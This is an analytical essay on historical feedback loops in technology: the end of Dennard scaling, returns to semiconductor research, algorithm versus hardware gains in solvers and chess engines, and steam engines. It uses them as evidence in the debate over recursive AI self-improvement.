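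Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that, over many generations, voltage had fallen only with the square root of transistor length. At that rate, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 raises power per unit of area by the same factor instead of leaving it unchanged. Designers also split each instruction into more, shorter steps, which let them double the clock frequency (the number of steps a processor takes each second) with each generation. Horowitz and colleagues put the total rise in power density at 30-fold in about two decades. González (2018) points out in *Trends in Processor Architecture* that by the early 1990s a processor already gave off more heat per unit of area than the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate.

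Processor performance rose by much less than the product of the gains in transistor count and clock frequency. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares Intel's 386 processor with the Pentium 4. Between 1986 and 2003, transistor count and clock frequency each rose 200-fold. The product of those gains is 40,000, but performance on standard test programs rose only about 1,000-fold.

Much of the difference is explained by Pollack's rule, the observation that a processor's performance grows roughly with the square root of its area. Doubling the number of transistors in a processor therefore makes it only about 40 per cent faster, partly because a more complicated processor needs disproportionately more wiring. Under this rule, 200 times as many transistors increase performance by a factor of about 14, for a combined gain of 2,800. Memory accounts for some of the rest. González reports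 that the delay in fetching data from memory improved by only about 7 per cent a year, so faster processors spent more of their time waiting for data.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the gate reaches its threshold voltage. Below that, a little current still leaks through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel. That energy depends on the chip's temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

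Leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts raises leakage tenfold at high operating temperatures. Two shrinks with k = 1.4 should halve all voltages. If this lowers the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.2, leakage rises at least a hundredfold. Keeping the threshold at 0.4 volts while lowering the supply voltage avoids this increase but makes the transistor slower.

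The industry reached this limit with the 90-nanometre generation, around 2004, when supply voltages were between 1 and 1.2 volts. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering both voltages further would increase the total power needed for the same performance. Horowitz and colleagues explain that designers by then deliberately accepted leakage power equal to about 30 per cent of switching power, because this gave the lowest total power. The insulation under the gate reached a limit at about the same time. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) notes that it was only a few atoms thick and that current was starting to pass through it too.

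Transistors could still shrink, but now at a constant voltage. The table below shows what one shrink with k = 1.4 does in each case.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per operation | × 0.36 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

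At a constant voltage, a chip that ran all its transistors at the highest speed would produce twice as much heat with each generation, and 32 times as much after five. Holding the clock frequency steady slows the increase to a factor of 1.4 per generation. Because heat still rises, designers also left parts of the chip switched off at any given moment, which engineers call "dark silicon".

Speed and energy use had improved together for decades, but from this point designers had to trade one against the other. In the terms Cannell used for brains, they had reached the Pareto frontier for a given generation of transistors. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, in a simple circuit, a small increase in speed at 1 volt required about 60 times as much energy as the same increase at 0.55 volts.

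### More processors instead of faster ones

The change surprised the industry. AnandTech recalled that in spring 2002 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second. By early 2004, Intel was describing 2005 to 2010 as the era of multi-core chips, which contain several processors, or cores.

Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel chips from before and after the change. The Pentium 4 570J of 2004 had about 125 million transistors, and the Core i7-4790K of 2014 had about 1.4 billion, or 11 times as many. The newer chip ran at 4.0 gigahertz, only slightly faster than the older one. It had four cores instead of one and was rated at 88 watts instead of 115.

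Several slower cores use less energy than one fast core doing the same work. Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006 that two more generations could put four times as many processors on a chip with no increase in total power, if the voltage could fall slightly. Each processor would be about 32 per cent faster, rather than twice as fast as under the original scaling rules.

But under Amdahl's law, a program that can run 80 per cent of its work in parallel is only 2.5 times as fast on four cores as on one, and at most five times as fast on any number. Higher clock frequencies had almost stopped improving serial speed, while chips could do more and more work in parallel.

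González reports that single-processor performance on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, grew 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22 per cent a year afterwards. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 20 months to three and a half years. Over ten years, performance would improve 66-fold at the earlier rate and about sevenfold at the later one.

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) used published SPEC results to estimate that programs running on one core became 28 times faster from 1996 to 2004, or 52 per cent a year, and then gained about 21 per cent a year until 2012. Other estimates of the later rate were lower, and Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia put it closer to 5 per cent. Benchmark scores also depend on memory and on the software that translates programs for the processor, so these rates do not measure transistors alone. Shape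 of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a straight line to 9,161 results published between 2017 and 2024 and found that scores were still rising although clock frequencies were not.

Dwindling gains from processor design also contributed to the slowdown, along with the end of falling voltages. González attributes roughly half of the earlier gains to better manufacturing and half to better processor design. Designers had already found most of the ways to make a processor work on several instructions from one program at once. They had also planned to split instructions into ever more steps. Some studies in the early 2000s put the ideal number at about 50, but later studies that accounted for power use found that far fewer was better, and designers stopped at about 20.

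Transistor scaling is one of the rare cases in which one gain stalled while another continued. Chipmakers kept fitting more transistors onto chips after clock frequencies levelled off, which suggests that higher frequencies had not been driving the growth in density. The pattern is consistent with density and speed having a common cause, the shrinking of transistors, that lost part of its effect. Transistors kept shrinking, but without lower voltages this no longer made higher speeds possible. The evidence is imperfect because chip designers could still use the growing number of cores for their own calculations, so the computing power available to them could rise without higher frequencies.

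Shape of Code's argument that Dennard scaling was a necessary condition for Moore's law is probably right for the decades when clock frequencies also rose, because chips with more and more transistors would otherwise have overheated. Once designers gave up higher frequencies and switched off idle parts, density could keep growing for years without Dennard scaling.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

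The steady pace of Moore's law depended on a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from spending rather than headcounts. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided it by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If a company's research budget grows tenfold while earnings double, the company counts as having five times as many researchers. From 1971 to 2014, transistor density grew steadily while this measure of effort rose 18-fold, so progress per researcher fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year.

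The rise in research effort ranges from eightfold under the narrowest definition of spending relevant to Moore's law to 26-fold under the broadest. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that figure reflects the growth of one company. Missing data on early companies could make the industry's rise look too large, but research effort rose under every definition.

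Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to describing this as ideas getting "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. On this view, it is unsurprising that the later doubling takes more researchers. Progress per researcher has fallen when measured as percentage growth but risen enormously when measured as transistors added.

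The returns to research, r, avoid this ambiguity because r is the number of times density doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If cumulative research rose 18-fold over that period, it doubled about four times, so r is about 5. The main uncertainty is how much research had been done by 1971. If it was only five years' worth at the 1971 rate, cumulative research rose about 50-fold and r is nearly 4. Even Intel's 347-fold increase would give an r of about 2.5.

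All these values are well above one, the level at which progress accelerates if research is automated. Returns in this sense can therefore be high even when productivity per researcher is falling. But people did most of the research, and the supply of researchers did not keep pace with chip density, which grew about 3 million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold. The extra researchers were enough to offset the growing difficulty of each doubling, so growth remained exponential.

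The figure for r describes transistor density, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it can do. Performance rose 1,000-fold between the 386 and the Pentium 4, much less than the increases in transistors and frequency would suggest. A similar calculation for the research that chips can do would give a lower r.

### Computers that help to design computers

Chips did contribute to their own improvement. Engineers use computers to lay out circuits, simulate them and check them for errors, and no one could place millions of transistors by hand. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a forecast that the industry used for planning. Its *2001 Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million in 2001, and would have cost $342 million, about 23 times as much, without the improvements in design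 tools since 1993. A later edition of ITRS put the hardware design cost at $15.7 million in 2009.

These figures are rough. Design & Reuse reports that the ITRS's well-known chart of design costs relied on data from one company and described a single design. Faster chips also don't account for the whole saving, since better software can do more on the same machine. Still, the estimate is large enough to show that the feedback mattered.

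Chip sales created a second feedback loop. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, write that computers at first had only a few buyers, such as the military and the space programme. As chips became better and cheaper, more industries bought them, and the sales paid for further improvements. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the wide usefulness of computers may also explain why research on chips expanded so much. Part of the 18-fold rise in research effort may therefore have been a result of progress as well as a cause.

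The interval between generations shortened from three years to two and then stopped shrinking, even though one might have expected two feedback loops to make each doubling of density take less time than the last.

One reason is that chips became harder to design as computers became faster. Suppose each two-year generation includes six months of waiting for computers to finish simulations. Computers that are twice as fast would cut the wait to three months and the generation to 21 months. But the next chip has twice as many transistors, and if simulating them takes twice as much computation, the wait is six months again and the faster computers have only prevented a delay. The ITRS found that design tools were not keeping up with chips. The number of transistors available grew faster than engineers' ability to use them well, a difference it called the design productivity gap.

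Planning may also have kept the pace steady. Bloom and colleagues observe that research programmes often treated the next doubling as a target. Companies that aim to double density every two years will hire as many researchers as that requires, and may see little reason to go faster. Chip factories are also expensive, and the ITRS warned that investment was at risk if the factories did not earn back their cost. Replacing factories more often would make it harder to earn back that cost.

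### Partial automation as a test

In the 2008 foom debate, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* used Moore's law for a thought experiment in which AI takes over the chip engineers' work. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, objected that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. If so, the two-year doubling time included the effect of this feedback, and there was no reason to expect faster doubling.

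Yudkowsky proposed testing this by imagining a sudden addition to what the process had produced so far and asking how much faster the process would then improve. In the bond example, an unexpected $10,000 would raise all later interest. Giving Intel's engineers faster computers would have had a much weaker effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the engineers had computers on their desks, but argued that the speed and price of those computers probably did not limit their research.

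Other participants disagreed about how important the computers were. One argued that engineers could hardly have developed the chips of the time without computer simulations. Another thought the main difficulty was getting the new, smaller circuits to work reliably, which no design program could do. Both can be right, because speeding up an indispensable tool may save little time if people and factories account for most of the time. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay that argues for steady returns to computing power, likewise treats chip design as only one of several technologies behind Moore's law.

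One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the feedback was already well under way and said that computers were doing more of the work in each generation. But the commenter also expected a dramatic change once humans dropped out of the loop and the feedback could run at closer to full speed. The two sides therefore disagreed less about full automation than about whether the existing process counted as self-improvement.

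The steady growth of Moore's law shows that feedback and high returns to research do not guarantee acceleration while people still do an essential part of the work. Machines never did all of the work, so we cannot infer from this history what would happen if they did. By Amdahl's law, the share of the work done by people limits the gain however fast computers become, so automating that last share could have a much larger effect than all the earlier automation.

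How much time automation would save depends on the work that remains. In 2001 the ITRS noted that manufacturing a chip took weeks, while designing and checking it took months or years. Automating the design of a new chip made with an existing process could therefore save most of the time. But to develop a new manufacturing process, engineers have to build equipment, run trials and find out why circuits fail, and faster thinking would shorten only part of that work.

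## Optimisation solvers and chess programs

The history of transistors doesn't show how much of the progress in computing came from better programs, because new programs usually ran on new machines. But many old programs still work, so researchers can measure software and hardware progress separately by running old and new programs on the same computer, or the same program on old and new computers. They have done this most thoroughly with solvers, which find the best answers to planning problems.

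Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable combination of quantities that meets a set of requirements, when costs and requirements are proportional to the quantities. *Optimization and OR* (Grötschel, 2024) gives the example of finding the cheapest mix of potatoes and beans that supplies enough protein and carbohydrate.

Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, since an airline cannot buy 2.7 aircraft. Rounding the linear answer may break a requirement or miss the best solution, so solvers split the problem into cases (at most two aircraft, or at least three) and solve a linear problem for each.

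Integer programming is NP-hard, like the travelling salesman problem, and each additional variable can double the number of cases. Much of the progress in solvers has come from methods that rule out large groups of cases early.

### Hardware gains and algorithm gains

Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, tracked CPLEX's speed on linear problems from 1988 to 2004. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the software became about 3,300 times as fast on a fixed machine, while machines became 1,600 times as fast. Together, these gains cut a two-month computation to about a second.

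Martin Grötschel's best-known figure comes from a single production-planning model, which would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives the corresponding solution times on one computer: 29.8 days with the 1988 code, 1.5 hours with the 1997 code and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 code. The 82 years therefore appears to be 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to account for the slower hardware of 1988. The model is also far from typical, since its speedup from better algorithms is 13 times Bixby's average.

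In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the best result from any leading solver of about 2001 with the best from 2020, running all the solvers on a modern computer. To measure the effect of hardware alone, they ran the same old code on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on the modern computer.

| Problems and period | Measured by | Hardware | Algorithms | Product |
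|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 | Bixby | 1,600 | 3,300 | 5.3 million |
| One production model, 1988–2003 | Grötschel | 1,000 | 43,000 | 43 million |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Integer, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

Some estimates of the combined gain are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a 780,000-fold algorithm gain for integer programming between 1991 and 2015 by a 570,000-fold hardware gain, for a total of about 450 billion. But a hardware gain of that size is typical of supercomputers, which grow mainly by adding processors, and solvers use extra processors poorly. The 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured is a better guide to what solver users got.

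The algorithm factor also depends on how it is measured. Bixby ran 1,892 integer models on twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, and compared each version with the one before. Multiplied together, the gains came to more than 29,000-fold. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the first and last of these versions on a similar number of models, with the same 30,000-second time limit. The average gain was only 68-fold.

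The direct comparison understates progress because the first version solved only 15 per cent of the models within the time limit, and each model it failed to solve counts as 30,000 seconds, however long it would have taken. The multiplied figure may overstate progress. Part of the later versions' gains came from models that the earliest versions could not solve at all, so few models may actually be solved 29,000 times faster.

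Koch and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. A standard collection of 240 integer problems included 149 that no old solver could solve, even with a day on a modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. The "speed-up" on this collection ranges from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve, so it leaves out the most important change, that many problems became solvable at all.

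None of these series shows acceleration. For linear programming, algorithm speed doubled about every 16 months in the period Bixby studied and about every six years in the later one. Hardware improvement also slowed, from a doubling every 18 months to one every four and a half years, as clock frequencies levelled off. The test problems differ between the two periods, but Bixby also found essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004.

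Integer programming solvers kept improving for longer. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), their speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed. Grötschel estimates that better algorithms made them about 6.5 million times faster from 1991 to 2023. If that is comparable with the 780,000-fold gain by 2015, the doubling time lengthened to more than two and a half years between 2015 and 2023.

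### A field that looked finished

In the mid-1980s, specialists generally expected faster machines but no more large gains in linear programming software, whose main algorithm, the simplex method, was nearly 40 years old. The 3,300-fold improvement came after that. Narendra Karmarkar had published a rival method in 1984, and the competition led researchers to improve both methods. Expert opinion that a design is near its limit, of the kind Cannell offers about the brain, can therefore be wrong by three orders of magnitude, although in this case the improvement took 16 years.

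The largest single jump in the speed of integer programming solvers came in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX was more than ten times as fast as the one before. It drew on some 30 years of published theory, almost none of which commercial solvers had used. Bixby describes a deliberate effort to put as many of these ideas as possible into one release.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that no single technique accounts for the gains since then. The techniques also affect one another. If one removes some variables from a problem, another may be able to remove more. But when developers switch one technique off, the others often make up part of the loss. We therefore cannot measure each technique alone and multiply the results to find the total gain.

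### The time leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the effects of hardware and software by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The solvers handle SAT problems, which generalise 3-SAT by allowing any number of yes-or-no variables in each condition.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) used a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 as the old computer and a Xeon from 2019 as the new one. It tested three solvers from each era on 200 problems each, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. It excluded solvers that use several processors at once because the old computer had only one. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

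| Solver | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer finished 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer finished 80. Each team had three solvers, and the teams tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one of a team's solvers finished. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, or slightly more. The newer solvers may have had an advantage because their developers could have practised on the problems, which came from competitions held up to 2012.

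Using the new computer and new solvers together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. This could happen even if neither improvement made the other more effective, because if many problems are about equally hard, two unrelated speed-ups can bring all of them under the 15-minute limit at once.

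The differences between individual solvers are better evidence that the two factors were not independent. Twenty years of hardware progress enabled Grasp to solve three more problems and MapleSAT to solve 118 more. MapleSAT was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern ones on the old computer, where it solved fewer problems than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect that MapleSAT's developers had tuned it to modern machines.

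### Making one program 53,000 times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that software, algorithms and chip architecture are the most promising sources of further speed now that transistors can hardly shrink. Their example is a program that multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). The figures below come from a version used for teaching at MIT, in which each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every step runs on the same computer and gives the same answer.

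| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Python | 21,042 | |
| Rewritten in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| Rewritten in C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops reordered to read memory in sequence | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler set to optimise the code | 55 | 3.3 |
| Work spread over all the processor cores | 3.0 | 18 |
| Matrices divided into small blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 |
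| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Programmer chooses the vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 |

Vector instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once. Each step shortens the running time left by the steps before it, so the gains multiply, and a job of nearly six hours ends up taking less than half a second. No single step is large compared with the total gain, and a skilled programmer could complete them all without waiting for a new chip. Yudkowsky expects an AI to find this kind of gain when it rewrites its own code.

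Such gains are much harder to find in programs that people have already tuned. Intel's ready-made library does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so anyone who used it had almost the whole 53,000-fold gain from the start. The final version reaches 42 per cent of the computer's theoretical top speed, so the same arithmetic could run at most 2.4 times faster on that machine. According to *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, future gains from software and architecture will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

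Part of the gain also came from decades of progress in chip design. On a computer with a single core and no vector instructions, the same changes would have made the program roughly 900 times as fast, rather than 53,000 times.

### Algorithms that need bigger machines

Some algorithms become useful only once a machine is large enough for them. In the 1960s, an integer programming code for the IBM 7094 had only magnetic tape for storage, so it had to follow each branch of cases to its end before trying another. Computers of the 1970s could keep many unfinished cases available and work on the most promising. Bixby considers this change more important than the computers' raw speed, because programmers could now try ideas that would not have worked before.

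Memory had a similar effect much later. In 2008, researchers published a linear problem with 29 million variables that no solver could handle, because the suitable algorithms needed about 256 gigabytes of memory. CPLEX solved it the next year in 139 days, using disk storage to make up for the missing memory. By about 2020, a large computer with modern software needed 16.5 hours. Any split of that 200-fold gain between hardware and algorithms would be somewhat arbitrary, since the fast algorithm needs the memory.

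Even with unlimited memory, the speedup from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method takes n² steps for n items and a new one takes n × log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times as fast with 1,000 items and about 50,000 times as fast with a million. People tend to attempt larger problems when they have faster computers, so better hardware raises the measured gain from the algorithm. Some methods for training AI models also save more computation at larger scales.

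Thompson and Sherry (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They found that algorithms for moderate-sized problems improved more slowly than Moore's law, while those for very large problems improved faster. Their survey also suggests that solvers improved more than most algorithms. About half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, and only 14 per cent had improved enough to transform their use. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites studies of solvers, games and deep learning in which algorithms contributed about as much as hardware. These studies may overstate the usual contribution of algorithms, because researchers tend to study fields where there was progress to measure.

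Better algorithms can also make extra cores less useful. Improved integer programming methods reduce the number of cases a solver must examine, sometimes to one, while extra cores mostly help by examining many cases at once. Koch and colleagues write that hardware and software progress now support each other less than they used to. Bixby describes a related problem in linear programming, where one fast method runs well on many cores except in its final stage, so Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding more.

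Developers can respond by choosing algorithms that suit the new machines. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs, which work best on dense tables of numbers, whereas the tables in planning problems are mostly zeros. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear programming solver designed for GPUs, based on a family of methods also used in image processing. GPUs had been available for years, but solvers could not benefit from them until developers changed the algorithm.

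### Chess ratings

Solvers measure speed, or how many problems a program finishes, while chess offers a scale of ability. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player who leads by d points should score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 60 points means a score of about 59 per cent, and a lead of 400 points means 91 per cent.

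A common rule of thumb is that doubling a chess engine's computation adds 50 to 70 rating points, and less among the strongest engines, which draw most of their games. At 60 points per doubling, a 20-fold gain in hardware would add about 260 points and a 50-fold gain in algorithms about 340. Together, the two gains would be equivalent to 1,000 times as much computation, but would raise the rating by only about 600 points, the sum of their separate effects.

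Running modern chess engines with less computing power indicates how much of the progress came from software. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov. In 2020 Michael Hippke limited the computing power available to Stockfish 8, a free chess engine, to imitate older machines. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the power of a 1997 home computer. Hippke estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994.

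These results are less certain than results from real old machines would be, because restricting computation does not reproduce an old computer's small memory. MapleSAT performed poorly on the Pentium III, which suggests that this difference can matter. Hippke also found that slow hardware weakened neural-network engines more than traditional ones, so the newest algorithms would not have been the best choice in 1994. Other researchers have used the progress of chess engines to estimate r, the returns to research.

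### Does each doubling buy the same step?

The essay on the "curve of capability" generalises from chess. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another some 20 years later. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large, but each doubled the machine's memory and felt like about the same improvement. The essay argues that, as a general rule in technology and in nature, each doubling of inputs brings about the same gain in ability. If so, inputs must keep multiplying for ability to keep rising by equal steps, and an AI that improved itself would soon need more inputs for each step than it could get quickly.

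Chess fits the rule over a wide range, but partly because Elo ratings are logarithmic, so adding points to a rating multiplies the odds. At 60 rating points per doubling of computation, each doubling multiplies the ratio of game points won to game points lost by 1.4, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 32. To predict an AI's rate of self-improvement, we would need to know how much more research a system does when its ability rises by one step, which chess ratings do not measure.

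The rule fits solvers less well. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so more than three doublings of computing time added very few solved problems. Better algorithms then made 149 problems solvable at once. In the time leap experiment, the same change of computer let one solver solve three more problems and another solve 118 more.

The essay describes a similar case in the game of Go. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest programs relied on hand-written knowledge, and some gained nothing from faster processors. New search methods made programs stronger and let them benefit from more computing power. The essay treats this as a return to the normal curve, but it also means that the curve holds only for algorithms that can use the extra computation. Finding such an algorithm can change the value of all existing hardware.

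Defenders of the rule could count a better algorithm as equivalent to many doublings of computation. The rule would then still hold, but it would no longer limit how quickly ability can grow, because a single idea might be worth ten doublings. One critic of the essay gave the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge in 1977. Extrapolations of computer speed suggested that it would not be factored for centuries, but volunteers using new methods factored it in 1994.

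The essay treats the rise of human intelligence as the one great exception to its rule. Brain size tripled, but ability grew much more because, the essay argues, apes were already highly developed and lacked only symbolic thought. For AI to make a comparable jump, researchers would have to neglect some essential ability for a long time and then add it to systems that were advanced in every other way. The essay considered this unlikely because people were working on every promising approach.

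Integer programming in 1998 came close to those conditions. Commercial solvers had fast linear programming algorithms and ran on fast machines, but they lacked ideas from decades of theory. Adding those ideas made them ten times as fast in one release. Such backlogs can therefore build up even in a competitive industry, because companies don't always build published ideas into their products. However, the jump was far smaller than the one the essay attributes to human evolution, and most of the backlog was in the product within about a year.

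None of these programs designed its successor. Better linear solvers made integer solvers faster, since an integer solver uses a linear one thousands of times, but the faster solvers did not help design better ones. Some later chess engines learn by playing against themselves, which improves their play but not the learning method. People found the new algorithms, wrote the code and decided what to try next, so making a solver a million times faster did not speed up research on the next version by the same factor.

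## Steam power from Newcomen to the steamship

Steam engines helped produce the coal that fuelled later engines and the iron used to build them, though, like solvers, they did not design their successors. Over two centuries, they also came to burn less coal for the same work, deliver more power for their size and turn machinery more smoothly.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it.

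### Coal burned for the same work

Engineers rated engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. One horsepower for an hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so an engine with duty D burns

84 × 1.98 million / D ≈ 166 million / D

pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The table uses this formula to combine the duties given by Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, with the coal figures for Newcomen engines in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018).

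| Engine | Duty, in millions | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen | 3.7 | 45 |
| Newcomen after many small improvements | 5.5 | 30 |
| Smeaton's version of the Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 17.6 |
| Watt, first engines | 18 | 9.2 |
| Watt, mature design | 26 | 6.4 |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | 50 | 3.3 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | 100 | 1.7 |

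John Smeaton almost doubled the duty by building a small model and varying one part at a time, without using any new principle. James Watt's 1769 patent covered a separate vessel for condensing the steam, which let the cylinder stay hot. The Cornish engine, developed in the mining district of Cornwall, added high-pressure steam, which did more work as it expanded.

On these figures, efficiency doubled about every 44 years before 1772 and about every 21 years from then until the early 1840s. After that, the best engines on land had little room to improve. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts coal use per horsepower-hour at 12.5 pounds for Watt's design, 5 pounds for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds for the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century. The best Cornish engines were therefore decades ahead of ordinary ones.

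### Power, cost and smooth motion

To be useful outside mines, an engine had to turn machinery as well as save coal. According to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), engines before the 1780s did almost nothing except pump water. A factory owner who wanted steam power usually had to pump water uphill and let it run back down over a waterwheel. Watt's rotative engines of the 1780s turned a shaft directly.

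The Cornish engine was far more efficient, but Farm Collector notes that it had no crank or flywheel and was enormous, with a piston that commonly travelled nine or ten feet. Lancashire cotton mills did not adopt it because, Crafts explains, they needed a reliable source of power, paid much less for coal than Cornish mines did, and would have had to pay more for the engine. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, had better valves that provided a uniform flow of power and reduced coal use.

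Between 1760 and 1830, steam power became cheaper to run but more expensive to install. Crafts estimates that in 1760 a horsepower of steam cost £42 to install and £33.50 a year to run, including interest and depreciation. By 1830 the annual cost had fallen to £20.40, but the installation cost had risen to £60. Both then fell, to £25 for installation and £8 a year for running by 1870, and to £15 and £4 by 1910.

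Engines also became more powerful. Smeaton's 1775 engine at Chacewater in Cornwall produced 72 horsepower. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) reports that it replaced two engines with a combined 60 horsepower. A century later, higher pressures and faster pistons let engineers get more power from machinery of a given size. In the ships covered by *A Review Of Marine Engineering During The Past Decade*, steam pressure nearly tripled in 19 years and pistons moved 40 per cent faster, while coal use per horsepower-hour fell by 28 per cent.

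### The loop of coal, iron and engines

*The Triumvirate* (2021) describes how the coal, iron and steam engine industries supplied one another. Engines drained coal mines, the coal fuelled engines and iron furnaces, other engines powered the furnaces' bellows, and some of the iron went into new engines. At Griff Colliery, near Coventry, a Newcomen engine cut the annual cost of raising water from £900 with horses to less than £150.

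At the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire, one trip round the loop took more than 30 years, from smelting iron with coke to running an engine that helped make more of it. In 1708 Abraham Darby leased a disused furnace there and smelted iron with coke, which is coal baked to remove impurities, instead of charcoal. By 1722 the works was casting whole engine cylinders. In the early 1740s it installed an engine that pumped water back upstream so that the waterwheel could drive the furnace bellows all summer.

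In a later and much quicker round of feedback, a better boring machine led to a better engine, and the engine to more iron, in about two years. In about 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that bored cylinders accurately. Watt, whose engine needed a closely fitting piston, wrote that a 72-inch cylinder would now be inaccurate by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence. The Hopkin Thomas Project reproduces Watt's list of the engines at work in February 1777. One drained Bloomfield Colliery, and another blew air into two iron furnaces at New Willey, where Wilkinson made iron.

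But this trip produced more iron, not another advance in engine design. The generation time, from one major design to the next one it helped make possible, was still decades. High-pressure engines needed strong boilers, and the Cornish boiler appeared 36 years after Watt's first commercial engines. Crafts dates the boiler that made high pressure worthwhile for mills later still, to the early 1840s.

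Some of the delay had little to do with technology. Most ironmasters did not adopt coke until the 1750s, four decades after Darby, and *The Triumvirate* finds no important invention in between that would explain the delay. Earlier failures had made ironmasters suspicious of coal, and cheap Swedish and Russian iron gave them little reason to invest. After Sweden restricted its output in 1747, prices rose and British firms built new furnaces that used coke.

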